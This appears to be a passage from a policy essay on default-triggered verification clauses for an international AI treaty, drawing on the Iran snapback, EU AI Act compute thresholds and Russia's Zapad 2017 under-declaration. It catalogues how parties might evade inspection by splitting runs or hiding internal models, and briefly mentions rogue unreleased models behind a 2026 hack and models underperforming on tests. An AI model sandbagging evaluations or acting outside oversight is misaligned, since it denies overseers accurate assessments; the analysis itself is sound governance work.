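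The negotiators solved the problem by having the Council vote on whether to continue sanctions relief, instead of whether to restore sanctions. Under Resolution 2231, any state in the deal could notify the Council of what it believed was a significant breach of the deal. If no member proposed a resolution within ten days to continue the relief, the Council's president had to propose one, according to a 2025 draft reproduced by the Jewish Virtual Library. Unless the Council adopted such a resolution within 30 days, the old sanctions returned. A veto could therefore help restore the sanctions but could not prevent their return. This mechanism became known as the snapback.

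The Council adopted the resolution unanimously, as the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015) records. Russia and China thus gave up a future veto without being sure when they would want it. Galbraith argues that such rules help a resolution pass because doubtful members no longer fear being stuck with the result.

Galbraith also separates three design choices: who can activate the mechanism, what standard they must apply, and how long it takes. In the snapback, a single state could activate it on the basis of its own belief, and the sanctions returned after 30 days. In a ratchet clause, a measurement would replace the belief, and no state would have to accuse another.

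### From notification to sanctions in thirty days

The first attempt to use the snapback failed because the members disagreed about who could activate it. The United States left the deal in 2018 but tried to trigger the snapback in August 2020 (Congressional Research Service, *Iran's Nuclear Program and UN Sanctions Reimposition*, 2026). The US argued in a letter circulated by the United Nations (2020) that the resolution named it as a participant and that leaving the deal had not changed this. Nearly all the other members rejected the argument and acted as if the sanctions had not returned.

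France, Germany and the United Kingdom had a stronger claim because they had stayed in the deal. They notified the Council on 28 August 2025. On 19 September, four of its fifteen members voted to continue the relief and nine voted against. A week later the Council also rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal to wait until 18 April 2026, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Security Council Resolution on Technical Extension of Resolution 2231* (2025). The Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolutions on Iran* records that the old resolutions were back in force on 28 September.

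The default rule probably decided the outcome. Nine votes would have been just enough to pass new sanctions, but Russia and China could have vetoed them. Under the snapback, their opposition did not change the timetable.

The same case shows the risk of relying on states to trigger a step. Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in 2019, but the three European governments waited about six years to act. Galbraith had predicted in 2015 that states would seldom use such powers, partly because a state that acts alone suffers politically. In a ratchet clause, the finding itself should trigger the step, without a government having to request it.

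The European governments' late notification also led to a legal dispute. They gave notice on 28 August 2025, 51 days before Resolution 2231 was due to expire on 18 October. Iran and Russia argue that the snapback was invalid. In a letter, Iran's Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls it "a clear abuse of process" and says that the old sanctions resolutions ended permanently on the original timetable. According to a document circulated by the United Nations (2025), states had to exhaust the deal's dispute procedure first. That procedure takes up to 35 days, and the notice period adds another 30. If the three governments had started the procedure on 28 August and it had run its full length, the sanctions would not have returned until 1 November, two weeks after the resolution expired. The governments maintained that they had already used the procedure, beginning in January 2020.

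The dispute continues. Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026) reports that Russia told the Council in September 2026 that the resolution had expired the previous October and the matter was closed. An AI treaty could avoid part of this argument by stating that a step already under way continues after any expiry date, and by setting a deadline for the dispute procedure without letting that procedure delay the step.

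### Sanctions without anyone to monitor them

The snapback formally restored the sanctions, along with a committee to oversee them and a panel of experts to report violations. But the Council had to approve the experts by consensus and could not agree on them for a year (Nichols, 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*). Even after the IAEA's board voted to refer Iran to the Council in September 2026, Russia and China opposed reviving the committee (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*).

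On 17 September the panel's mandate was about to run out. Eleven Security Council members voted to extend it, but Russia and China vetoed the extension. The Associated Press's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026) notes that a Russian veto had ended similar monitoring of North Korea in 2024.

The sanctions needed no further decision and took effect on schedule, but the monitoring did need one and never started. Drafters of an AI treaty should expect inspections to stall in the same way if inspectors' appointments, budgets or visas need consensus after a step begins. They could name the inspectors and several replacements in advance, and fund the next tier of verification before it is needed.

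France has mentioned one alternative, a monitoring team outside the UN like the one several countries set up for North Korea. An AI treaty could similarly let each state send its own inspectors whenever the joint body can't work. Since states in bilateral treaties nearly always inspect each other, this might be the better arrangement from the start.

### The EU threshold that has not moved

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission change the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP without new legislation. *Article 51* requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for instance because algorithms have improved.

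The European Commission's *Article 97* lets a change take effect by default unless the European Parliament or the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, objects within three months. Either can extend this period by another three months. An objection requires a majority of all members of Parliament or a qualified majority in the Council, so one government cannot block the change alone.

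The threshold stays the same, though, until the Commission adopts a change. In April 2026, according to Bertuzzi (2026), *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, experts and EU governments were urging the Commission to update the threshold, which tens of models were expected to pass within months, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still sets it at 10^25. The rule makes a change hard to block once the Commission has proposed it, but the Commission has no deadline for proposing one.

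The governments and experts also disagreed about whether to raise or lower the threshold. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their companies. A Commission spokesperson told the law firm Pinsent Masons that many models were probably above the threshold, while the Chinese developer DeepSeek had reached frontier capabilities with less compute. The first point is a reason to raise the threshold and the second a reason to lower it. If training has become three times as efficient each year since the Act took effect in August 2024, the threshold would need to fall to about 8 × 10^23 by December 2026 to cover the same capability. The threshold should instead rise if it is meant to cover only the most advanced models.

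A treaty has to specify what its threshold is meant to track. If that is a fixed level of capability, writing a yearly reduction of the threshold into the treaty would keep the rule up to date even if officials did nothing.

### A sample clause

The following clause is illustrative. It applies to two states, A and B, which already report their training runs and chips to each other.

1. *Indicator.* The indicator is the best score of any model in either state on the tests in Annex 1.
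2. *Level.* The level is 100 points. A model reaches it when the upper end of the 90% confidence interval for its score is at least 100.
3. *Finding.* Three experts test each new large model and publish a finding by majority within 14 days. Each state names one expert, and the third comes from a list in Annex 2. If a seat is empty for more than five days, the next person on that state's list, or on the Annex 2 list, fills it. If the experts publish nothing in time, the model counts as having reached the level.
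4. *Step.* From the day of the finding, neither state may move AI chips out of a declared data centre or delete training records. From day 30, each state admits the other's inspectors to every data centre with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, at 48 hours' notice.
5. *Default.* The step takes effect on those dates unless both states agree in writing to postpone it. Either may ask for a new test, but a request or a dispute does not delay the step. The inspectors' visas and budget need no further approval.

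A separate trigger for installed chips, which the clause would need during a pause, could use the same five parts.

Part 3 deals with a panel that cannot or will not report. If a missing report counts as a crossing, a state that wants inspections might obstruct the panel, so the replacement lists matter as much as the deadline. Part 4 includes a freeze because 30 days is long enough to empty a data centre. Galbraith gives a military example of the same danger, where countries that know their authority to use force will end in 60 days fight harder until then.

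### A disputed crossing, day by day

Suppose a company in state A trains a model that scores 97, with an interval from 92 to 102. The experts vote two to one that it has reached the level. A objects that some test questions leaked into the training data and made the score too high. The table compares the sample clause with a version in which the inspections and the freeze each need the approval of both states.

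| Day | Both states must approve | The step stands unless both reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The experts publish their finding and A objects | The experts publish their finding and A objects; chips and records stay where they are |
| 7 | A asks for a new test before it will discuss inspections | A asks for a new test, which the experts begin |
| 14 | B proposes inspections and A declines | A asks B to postpone; B offers 30 days in return for the model's training records, and A declines |
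| 30 | The chips can still move and there are no inspections | B gives notice of its first inspection |
| 32 | A and B are discussing who should write the new questions | B's inspectors enter a data centre in A, and A may inspect in B |
| 60 | The new test gives 98, with an interval from 94 to 102; A disputes the method | The new test gives the same result, and inspections continue |
| 90 | There is still no agreement | Both states have had two months of access |

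At METR's rate since 2023, the newest models on day 90 can handle tasks about 1.6 times as long as the newest models on day 0 could. In the left-hand column, A has broken no rule in that time. B can't tell whether A has something to hide or just dislikes inspectors, and if B responds by speeding up its own programme, A can reasonably complain. In the right-hand column, A could also keep the inspectors out, but only by openly breaking the treaty on day 32.

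A's objection might also be correct. Suppose the leak was real and the model's true score was 90. A would have revealed the layout of its data centres for no good reason, whereas under the approval rule it would have lost nothing. Under the standing rule, mistakes harm the state that opposes inspection instead of the state that wants it. If missing inspection is five times as harmful as needless inspection, the standing rule is better whenever the finding has more than a one in six chance of being right, and few findings by a competent panel would be weaker than that.

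### Ratification, sovereignty and a closed gate

A legislature might refuse to ratify duties that grow later, or object that an international panel is making law. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a US federal appeals court declined to treat as enforceable law a later decision by the parties to the Montreal Protocol about exemptions for the pesticide methyl bromide. The court reasoned in part that doing so would raise constitutional problems about handing lawmaking to an international body.

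This objection applies less to the sample clause because the legislature approves every tier as part of the text. The experts only determine whether a model has reached the level. A treaty that let them create new tiers would be much harder to defend. The AI Act offers a compromise for changes to the level itself. Either Parliament or the Council can revoke the Commission's power at any time, but changes already in force remain.

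Ratification may also leave gaps in domestic law. The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997 but did not pass its implementing law, which covers inspections of private plants, until October 1998. A similar delay would make a 30-day step meaningless, so states should pass the laws for every tier before the treaty takes effect. A later legislature could still repeal them.

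The sovereignty objection is partly about consent. Both states agree to the inspections when they sign, but a government ten years later may feel bound by a choice it would never have made. Most treaties have this effect, but a ratchet clause is harder to accept because the later government gives up more than the earlier one had to. Galbraith's test for whether the Security Council can lawfully hand over the power to activate such a mechanism is useful here, although it concerns UN law and not treaties. It requires enough protection against arbitrary use, either in the choice of who activates the mechanism or in the standard they apply. Galbraith thought the snapback, which rests on one state's belief, passed "with little room to spare". A published test score and a panel with members from both sides give more protection than that.

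Resolution 2231 is weaker evidence that great powers will accept such a rule for themselves. Russia and China gave up a veto, but the sanctions and inspections applied to Iran. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty is better evidence because the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of their own tests, though each could avoid most inspections by keeping its explosions small.

The most serious objection is that a state can refuse to let inspectors in, and no default rule can force it to admit them. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that UN inspectors had been unable to verify Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium since Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025. The stockpile included 440.9 kilograms enriched up to 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade. The return of sanctions had not restored the inspectors' access.

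A default rule fixes the date on which refusal becomes a violation. In the example, B knows on day 32 that A is refusing, whereas under the approval rule it might negotiate for three months before concluding that A would never agree. B needs that time to respond. In Gan's model, even if monitoring costs half as much as in the baseline, a two-month delay in restarting after a finding moves the last date at which the agreement is supportable from month 31.8 to month 25.4. A refusal is not proof of a secret programme, so B might reasonably respond in stages, first by suspending A's access to B's data centres and then by preparing to restart development. The treaty should list these responses in advance, because B would lose the time saved by the default rule if it had to negotiate with its allies, or with A, about what a refusal means.

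## Preventing parties from hiding or timing a crossing

Every party to a ratchet clause knows the trigger level in advance and can plan around it. A government that dislikes inspection may be able to avoid it without barring inspectors, by keeping its official score just under that level. A party may also want to bring a crossing forward, because a shared trigger opens both states' data centres to inspection.

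### What an inspector might see

| Tactic | How a party might use it | What an inspector might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Staying just below the level | A company ends a training run at 97% of the threshold | Many declared figures slightly under the line and few slightly over it |
| Splitting one activity into several | A company declares one project as four smaller runs | Runs that share staff, data or code |
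| Delaying a test or an announcement | A finished model waits months for its official test | A longer gap than usual between the end of training and the test |
| Keeping a strong model internal | Engineers use a model that no customer ever sees | Heavy chip use with no product to explain it |
| Rushing work through | A company starts runs or moves chips in the last weeks before a step | A burst of activity as scores approach the level |
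| Accusing a rival of crossing early | A government cites secret evidence and demands inspections | A claim that the testing panel can't check |

Most of these signs also have innocent explanations. A company may stop a run because the money ran out, or hold back a model to fix its faults. Inspectors therefore learn more from patterns than from single cases. Suppose a state declares twelve runs within a few per cent of the threshold, and eleven are below it. If each run were equally likely to land on either side, the chance of at least eleven landing below would be about 0.3%. But few states do twelve runs of that size in a year, so a pattern could take a long time to appear.

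### When a delay pays

Suppose that crossing the trigger level would burden a state by 10 units a month, in expense, disruption and lost secrets. A six-month delay saves it 60 units. If holding back its model costs 30, the state gains 30 by waiting. In general, a delay pays if

b × t > c

where b is the monthly burden, t is the length of the delay in months and c is what the delay costs.

If negotiators divide the step into four equal ones, each adds a burden of only 2.5 units a month. A party that delays one of them for six months avoids 15 units of burden but still loses 30, so delaying is no longer worthwhile. Three steps would also be enough, since each delay would avoid 20 units, but four leave a larger margin in case a party loses less by delaying than the negotiators think.

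This assumes the state pays for each delay separately, as it would if it held back a finished model and then returned to its original schedule. If it instead slowed its whole programme by six months, all four crossings would come six months late, and it would again save 60 at a cost of 30. But the other side has much less reason to mind a real slowdown, because the capability also arrives later.

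Delays are more worrying when a state loses little by them, as when it postpones an official test of a model that a company's engineers can already use. If the state loses 5 units by delaying, it still gains overall with four steps, and negotiators would need at least twelve to remove the gain. Small steps therefore discourage a state from holding back its technology but do little to stop it from postponing the official test.

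A shared trigger weakens the incentive to delay a crossing, because a state that delays also postpones its own access to the rival's data centres. If that access is worth 5 units a month to the state, the net burden of a single large step falls from 10 units a month to 5, and a six-month delay saves 30 units, the same amount the state loses by delaying. A state that values the access at 15 units a month would gain from an early crossing, so it has a reason to accuse its rival of having crossed.

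Small steps make the treaty more complicated because each needs its own trigger level, finding, trained staff and fallback. If every finding has a 20% chance of starting a dispute, the chance of at least one dispute rises from 20% with one step to 59% with four. Each dispute would be about a smaller burden, so the losing side might give way more easily. But a government might also let a small violation pass when it would have punished a large one. If the trigger levels are very close together, ordinary measurement error could leave the panel unsure which tier applies.

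### The Vienna Document and Zapad 2017

States have exploited known thresholds in military transparency rules for years. Under the Vienna Document, the 57 states in the Organization for Security and Cooperation in Europe (OSCE) tell one another about their forces and larger exercises. According to the OSCE, a 1975 forerunner required notice of exercises with at least 25,000 personnel. The Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document* lists current thresholds that are much lower, and an exercise that reaches any one of them requires notice.

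| | Troops | Tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Artillery pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notify the other states at | 9,000 | 250 | 500 | 250 |
| Invite observers at | 13,000 | 300 | 500 | 250 |
| Declared for Zapad 2017 | 12,700 | 250 | 430 | 200 |

Zapad ("West") was a joint exercise that Russia and Belarus held from 14 to 20 September 2017. Belarus notified the OSCE of 12,700 troops, 300 short of the number that would have required observers. Oxford Analytica's *Russian war games may alarm but have limited scope* breaks this down into 7,200 Belarusians, 3,000 Russians in Belarus and 2,500 troops in Russia. According to NATO (2017), Russia filed no notice of its own, on the grounds that so few troops would exercise on its territory.

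Outside estimates were all far higher, but the largest was about five times the smallest. Before the exercise, Poland expected about 100,000 troops, Lithuania 140,000 and Ukraine 240,000. A study by the British defence think tank RUSI put the number at 65,000 to 70,000, and the NATO article later gave 60,000 to 70,000. Giles (2018), in *Russia Hit Multiple Targets with Zapad-2017*, cites two lower estimates, of 45,000 and about 48,000.

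The most useful check, in RUSI's *Zapad-2017*, required no secret intelligence and compared the troop numbers Russia declared with the equipment it declared. Russia said 2,500 troops would exercise on its own soil with 110 tanks, 200 armoured vehicles and 50 artillery pieces. Units with that much equipment normally have about 4,700 soldiers. Replacing 2,500 with 4,700 raises the exercise's total to 14,900 troops, which is over the observer threshold. The calculation assumes the units were at full strength, so it is not conclusive, but it would have given an inspector a good reason to ask for a count. Russia had also requested 4,162 railway carriages for transport to Belarus, compared with 125 in 2015 and 50 in 2016.

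The wider disagreement was about which troops belonged to the exercise. RUSI reports that the commander of Russia's airborne troops said three of his divisions would take part. Together with a reconnaissance brigade, they would come to at least 19,000 soldiers, but Russia had left them out of its declaration. Giles warns against the opposite mistake of counting everything that happens in Russia at the same time, because the same method would turn many small, unrelated NATO exercises into one huge one. An AI treaty would need to define what counts as part of a single training run before anyone has an interest in the answer.

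Russia's declarations over a decade are stronger evidence than one exercise. NATO lists the troop numbers Russia declared for ten annual exercises from 2008 to 2017. For the six in the western and southern military districts, where the Vienna Document applies, Russia declared between 8,000 and 12,700 troops, always below 13,000. For the four in the central and eastern districts, which NATO describes as outside the agreement, it declared 12,000, 20,000, 95,000 and 100,000. NATO is not neutral, but these are Russia's own figures. A Russian general, Yuri Netkachev, told a newspaper that Russia had "officially underestimated" the 8,000 troops it declared for its 2008 exercise, to avoid inviting observers. Days after that exercise ended, Russian forces that had stayed near the border entered Georgia.

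Russia also used other tactics from the list. According to RUSI, it declared one large exercise in 2009 as three separate ones. It also held "snap" exercises, which need no prior notice because the units themselves get no warning. The chief of the Russian General Staff reported 24 large ones by November 2017, and some reportedly involved about 150,000 troops. The exemption makes sense, but it let Russia hold its largest exercises without advance notice. An AI treaty might create a similar gap if it exempted emergency security work or short experiments from reporting.

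The accusers also harmed themselves. Senior NATO figures repeated the estimate of 100,000, which Giles says had no visible basis in evidence. He writes that unsupported claims, including one of 240,000, made Ukraine less likely to be trusted in future. After the exercise, Moscow used the lower estimates to argue that Western fears had been wildly exaggerated, even though those estimates were still more than three times the declared number.

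Foreign observers could still see some of the exercise even though it was declared below the threshold. Belarus invited observers and defence attachés from many countries, and Giles considers the opportunities to study the exercise there better than ever before. Russia offered only a strictly controlled visitors' day near St Petersburg, so the threshold mattered most for Russia, which was least willing to be watched.

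The OSCE states did not close the gap. The OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *Parliamentary measure aims to modernize sharing of military information* (2012) describes a resolution to lower the notification thresholds. That year the states adopted a decision that only encouraged voluntary notice of exercises below them. Russia and the NATO members have each wanted to modernise the Vienna Document, but never at the same time. The states also had few ways to check a suspicious number, because a state can refuse further inspections after hosting three in a year. The Strategist's *Zapad 2017* notes that the document is a political agreement, not a treaty. RUSI's *RDS Special* called Zapad only a possible violation.

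In February 2022, the Baltic states asked about Russian forces gathering in Belarus. Russia's ambassador there replied that the forces were below the notification limit and "therefore there is nothing to worry about", according to the encyclopedia article *Vienna Document*. Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine that month. Russia had used the limit to argue against a closer look, which is a good reason for an AI treaty to allow some inspections below every trigger level, as the Threshold Test Ban Treaty did for small nuclear tests.

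### Behaviour around AI compute thresholds

There is no documented case of an AI developer sizing a training run to stay under a legal compute threshold. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) studied how companies might obey the letter of the EU's AI Act while defeating its purpose. They found little documentation of such behaviour so far and relied mostly on examples from other industries. In one, Chrysler designed a small car so that US environmental rules would treat it as a light truck. It then avoided a tax on trucks by importing the cars with rear seats, as passenger vehicles, and removing the seats afterwards.

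Outsiders could easily miss developers keeping training runs just under a compute threshold, so the lack of known cases doesn't show that it isn't happening. Epoch AI has identified 33 models that probably used at least 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, and another 22 that it believes used less but can't rule out. When a company publishes no details, Epoch AI estimates compute from test scores, and these estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore easily appear to have used anything from 3.6 × 10^24 to 1.8 × 10^25. Errors that large would make a cluster of runs just under the threshold look like an ordinary spread.

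The companies may also have had little to gain. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that making an AI system comply with the AI Act can cost up to €400,000. Epoch AI reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a mid-sized model from early 2025, cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Few developers would weaken a model to save around 1% of its cost. A treaty that opened data centres to a rival's inspectors would be a much heavier burden, so negotiators can infer little from good behaviour under current law.

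backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, quotes Anthropic as stating that its frontier models mostly used no more than 10^26 FLOP, and often considerably less, including training after the first stage. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at the same level. But a commenter notes that the statement covers only most of the year's Claude models, so the strongest ones may have used more. The figures are weak evidence that Anthropic stayed under the threshold deliberately, since more efficient training would produce the same figures and the company's SB 53 compliance document suggests that it is not avoiding the law. They matter more because, if leading models need so little compute, a party could stay under a threshold of 10^26 FLOP without giving up much.

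### Making the indicator harder to game

Using more indicators makes it harder for a party to manipulate all of them. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers pace themselves partly by pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A developer could therefore stay within a loss limit while making its models much more capable in the second stage. Compute totals and capability tests would cover both stages.

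Extra indicators are not enough if the same party reports them all, as Zapad shows. The declared figures for the exercise were below the observer threshold on all four indicators, which were useful mainly because the troop and equipment figures did not match. Inspectors could similarly compare a declared training run with the data centre's electricity use, its number of chips and the finished model's score. These comparisons would not expose a party that reported false but consistent figures for all of them, or one that trained its model elsewhere.

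Applying a threshold to total compute over a period prevents developers from evading it by splitting training into smaller runs. Three runs of 4 × 10^24 FLOP each would stay below a per-run threshold of 10^25, but their total of 1.2 × 10^25 would exceed the same threshold applied over twelve months. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) recommends also counting further training of an existing model and the reuse of one model to build another. Rules based on totals need to define which work is related, or a country could avoid them by dividing a project between two companies. They would also cover developers that do many small, harmless runs.

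Averaging test scores makes it less useful for a state to time a single good or bad result, but the average responds slowly to real change. If a state's best score jumps from 80 to 120 and the trigger level is 100, a six-month average takes three months to reach the trigger. Averaging therefore works better for measures of compute than for measures of capability.

Random test dates make it harder to prepare for an inspection. If tests take place on the first day of each quarter, a laboratory can use a strong model all year and show inspectors a weaker one on the four test days. If each month instead carries a one in three chance of an unannounced test, the average is still four tests a year, but the laboratory has less than a 1% chance of getting through a year without one. Surprise helps only if the testers can find and identify the strongest model. Random dates also would not stop a model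 from performing below its true ability on a test.

### Reaching models that nobody announces

A trigger that depends on a product launch encourages developers to keep their best models for internal use. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* notes that whether a company can get around a threshold with an unreleased model depends on how thoroughly regulators check reports and whether they look for such models. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face came from unreleased models and that SB 53 did not cover it. OpenAI had opposed the law but then asked California to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). In a treaty, the duty to test should begin when a model finishes training, or earlier if engineers are already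 using it for research.

Someone still has to know that the model exists. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to give outside evaluators access to internal systems and data comparable to what its own risk teams have. This would make an internal model much harder to hide from them, though not necessarily from a rival state. In its October assessment, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence, and whether its findings depended on that evidence, even when it couldn't describe the evidence itself. A treaty could adopt this rule so that a panel can at least warn the other side that part of its finding depends on evidence it can't describe.

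Measures of how a model is used could also help, and Painter (2025) suggests in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* that some triggers be based on them as useful tests get harder to make. If a company's engineers hand most of their work to a model, that is some evidence of the model's ability, even if no one has tested it. However, the company keeps the records and could describe the same work in several ways.

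Dean and Larsen (2026) conclude in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that basic logs of how a company uses its chips would not withstand strong pressure to cheat, but that further auditing could limit the error to about 6%. That is accurate enough to track a slowdown, but a large secret training run could fit within the error. At a site with 100,000 H100s, 6% of the chip time is equivalent to 6,000 H100s. Over 100 days, these could perform about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, five times the EU's threshold.

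Employees may notice activity that is missing from the logs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expects whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well and cites strong precedents. Their effectiveness depends heavily on how many people are protected. If 200 people know about a hidden model and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report is 87%. If the law protects only 20 of them and the others stay silent, the chance drops to 18%. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed eligibility in this way. Whistleblowing will also expose fewer violations as AI takes over more of the research and fewer people need to know about a project. It may fail completely in a country where reporting to foreign inspectors counts as treason.

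### Rushing, refusing and accusing

Parties have a reason to rush when new rules exempt whatever they finished before the step, as with the old nuclear protocol that Saudi Arabia signed just in time. An AI treaty could apply each new tier to training already under way and to every model completed in the previous twelve months. A company that rushed to finish a run in the final weeks would then still have to open its records. It could avoid this only by predicting the crossing more than a year ahead, which has been very difficult at the recent pace of progress. But inspectors can review only records that exist, so the duty to keep them has to start on the treaty's first day. The rule also can't undo what a state has already learned from the model.

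A party could easily delay a finding by refusing access unless refusal had a consequence. The treaty could presume, from the day testers request access, that a party refusing them has crossed the trigger level. In the delay model, a party that refused for six months would then gain nothing, because it would be subject to the stricter inspections throughout. The AI Act's presumption of systemic risk is a milder version. The law firm Quinn Emanuel explains that a developer can contest it with evidence that the model lacks high-impact capabilities or poses no such risk. An AI treaty should also let parties contest the presumption with evidence, but the stricter tier should apply while the panel considers it.

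A presumption is also open to abuse. A government that wanted inspections could ask to see something its rival would never show, such as a military laboratory, and treat the refusal as a crossing. The treaty would have to list in advance what testers may ask for. It could also give each state a few challenges a year and take one away whenever the panel finds no support for an accusation. States would then have a reason to save their challenges for cases with evidence behind them, such as a mismatch between declared chips and electricity use. Governments could still make their claims in the press, as several did before Zapad. The presumption also doesn't help with sites the testers don't know about, because it applies only when a state refuses a request.

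## Deciding when verification may loosen and how parties may leave

A party that can't hide or delay a threshold crossing may still argue later that strict inspection is no longer necessary, or it may leave the treaty. Drafters therefore have to decide whether the clause can only tighten verification or can also loosen it. Under a one-way clause, a stricter tier stays in force until both states amend the treaty. A two-way clause also names a condition for returning to the milder tier. Bengio and colleagues wanted regulation to loosen in a similar way if AI progress slowed.

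### The case for each kind of clause

The main argument for loosening is that unneeded monitoring makes the agreement less valuable to both countries. In Gan's model, each prefers the lowest monitoring intensity that still deters a breakout. If the treaty has raised monitoring to 0.0539 findings per month by month 18, and the two states then scrap enough chips to restore the original 12-month response window, deterrence would again need only 0.0319. Under a clause that only allows tightening, they would have to keep the higher intensity, and the agreement would be worth 1.044 to each instead of 1.638. Some of the extra monitoring would be useful insurance, but a government that expects every false alarm to tighten monitoring permanently will probably demand a much higher trigger level before it signs.

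The argument against allowing requirements to loosen is that it gives people a reason to push them down. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects organisations with a stake in AI development to work hard at satisfying any condition for relaxing a limit, whatever its purpose. Others might try to keep the limit after it stopped being useful. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* relies on consensus in its Executive Council to resist short-term pressure to relax thresholds, but amendments that strengthen its main articles need the same consensus.

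A fall in a country's best test score can also be misleading, because a developer may have withdrawn a model whose weights could survive in copies. Chips can't be copied, so it would make sense to loosen verification when their number falls, and to be much more reluctant when only a test score does.

### A lower level for loosening

If verification tightens and loosens at the same level, inspections will keep starting and stopping when a score hovers around it. The usual remedy is hysteresis, setting the level for loosening below the level for tightening. In the table, inspections start at a score of 100. They end when the score drops below 100 in the third column and below 90 in the fourth.

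| Month | Score | One level | Two levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | Reports | Reports |
| 2 | 101 | Inspections | Inspections |
| 3 | 99 | Reports | Inspections |
| 4 | 102 | Inspections | Inspections |
| 5 | 97 | Reports | Inspections |
| 6 | 101 | Inspections | Inspections |
| 7 | 96 | Reports | Inspections |
| 8 | 89 | Reports | Reports |

The rules change six times with one level and twice with two.

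The gap between the tightening and loosening levels should depend on the measurement error. Suppose the true score stays at 100 and each monthly reading has a random error with a standard deviation of four points. If the rules tightened and loosened at the same level of 100, they would change about five or six times a year. With a loosening level of 90, the chance of wrongly ending inspections within a year is about 7%. Requiring two consecutive readings below 90 cuts that chance to less than 0.1%.

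A wide gap, however, would keep a country under inspection if its score settled at 93, even though that score would never have triggered inspection. One solution might be to also end inspections after two years without a reading of 100, much as a chemical plant stays open to inspection for three calendar years after its last large batch.

Loosening should also be easy to reverse. If the states stop using the network taps but leave them installed, or cut the random sample from 3,000 records to 300, they can tighten again within days. If they dismantle the equipment and dismiss the inspectors, they would need the full preparation time again, and the trigger level would have to be lower to allow for it.

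### Four tests for a relaxation condition

Finke studied when states should relax a limit on training compute, not when they should relax verification. The scenario is an agreement between the NATO members and China, with some weaker states outside it. Finke judges each possible condition by four tests:

- *Accuracy:* does it show whether the risks have really fallen, even when people try to manipulate it?
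- *Verifiability:* can all the parties tell when it has been met?
- *Sovereignty:* does it leave states enough freedom to change their minds?
- *Precedent:* has something similar worked in an earlier treaty?

Finke gives accuracy the most weight, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent.

| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
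| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI development project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions specified later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

Progress in safety is the most accurate basis for loosening verification, but there is no agreed way to measure it. In one test that Finke describes, people spent 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from a protected model, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. Relaxing a treaty's limits after the first result would have been premature.

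Older treaties offer little guidance. Finke surveyed agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defence, climate and the ozone layer, and found none that set specific criteria for ending the agreement entirely. Most of their exit rules deal with a state that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its aim.

Finke therefore recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxation, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions by the end of the five years, they could extend the agreement for two years or terminate it. Finke bases this proposal on the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed states mainly to research and led to the Montreal Protocol two years later. Unlike the convention, Finke's agreement would include restrictions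 from the start.

Postponing the decision is reasonable while the science is unsettled, but a state that wanted to resume development could apparently reject every proposed condition, refuse to extend the agreement and wait for it to end. The current verification tier should therefore remain in force by default until the parties accept a condition for loosening it.

The accuracy test is also easier to meet for verification than for limits on development, because relaxing those limits requires states to know that stronger AI would be safe enough. To relax inspection, they need to know only that they would still find a violation in time to respond, which depends on chips, catch-up times and the quality of the monitoring.

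### The escalator clause of 1936

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. Japan gave notice that it would end the treaty, which lapsed at the end of 1936. In March 1936, the United States, Britain and France signed the Second London Naval Treaty as a successor, without Japan. NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* reproduces the successor's text, which had two ways of loosening the limits if a country outside the treaty did not keep to them.

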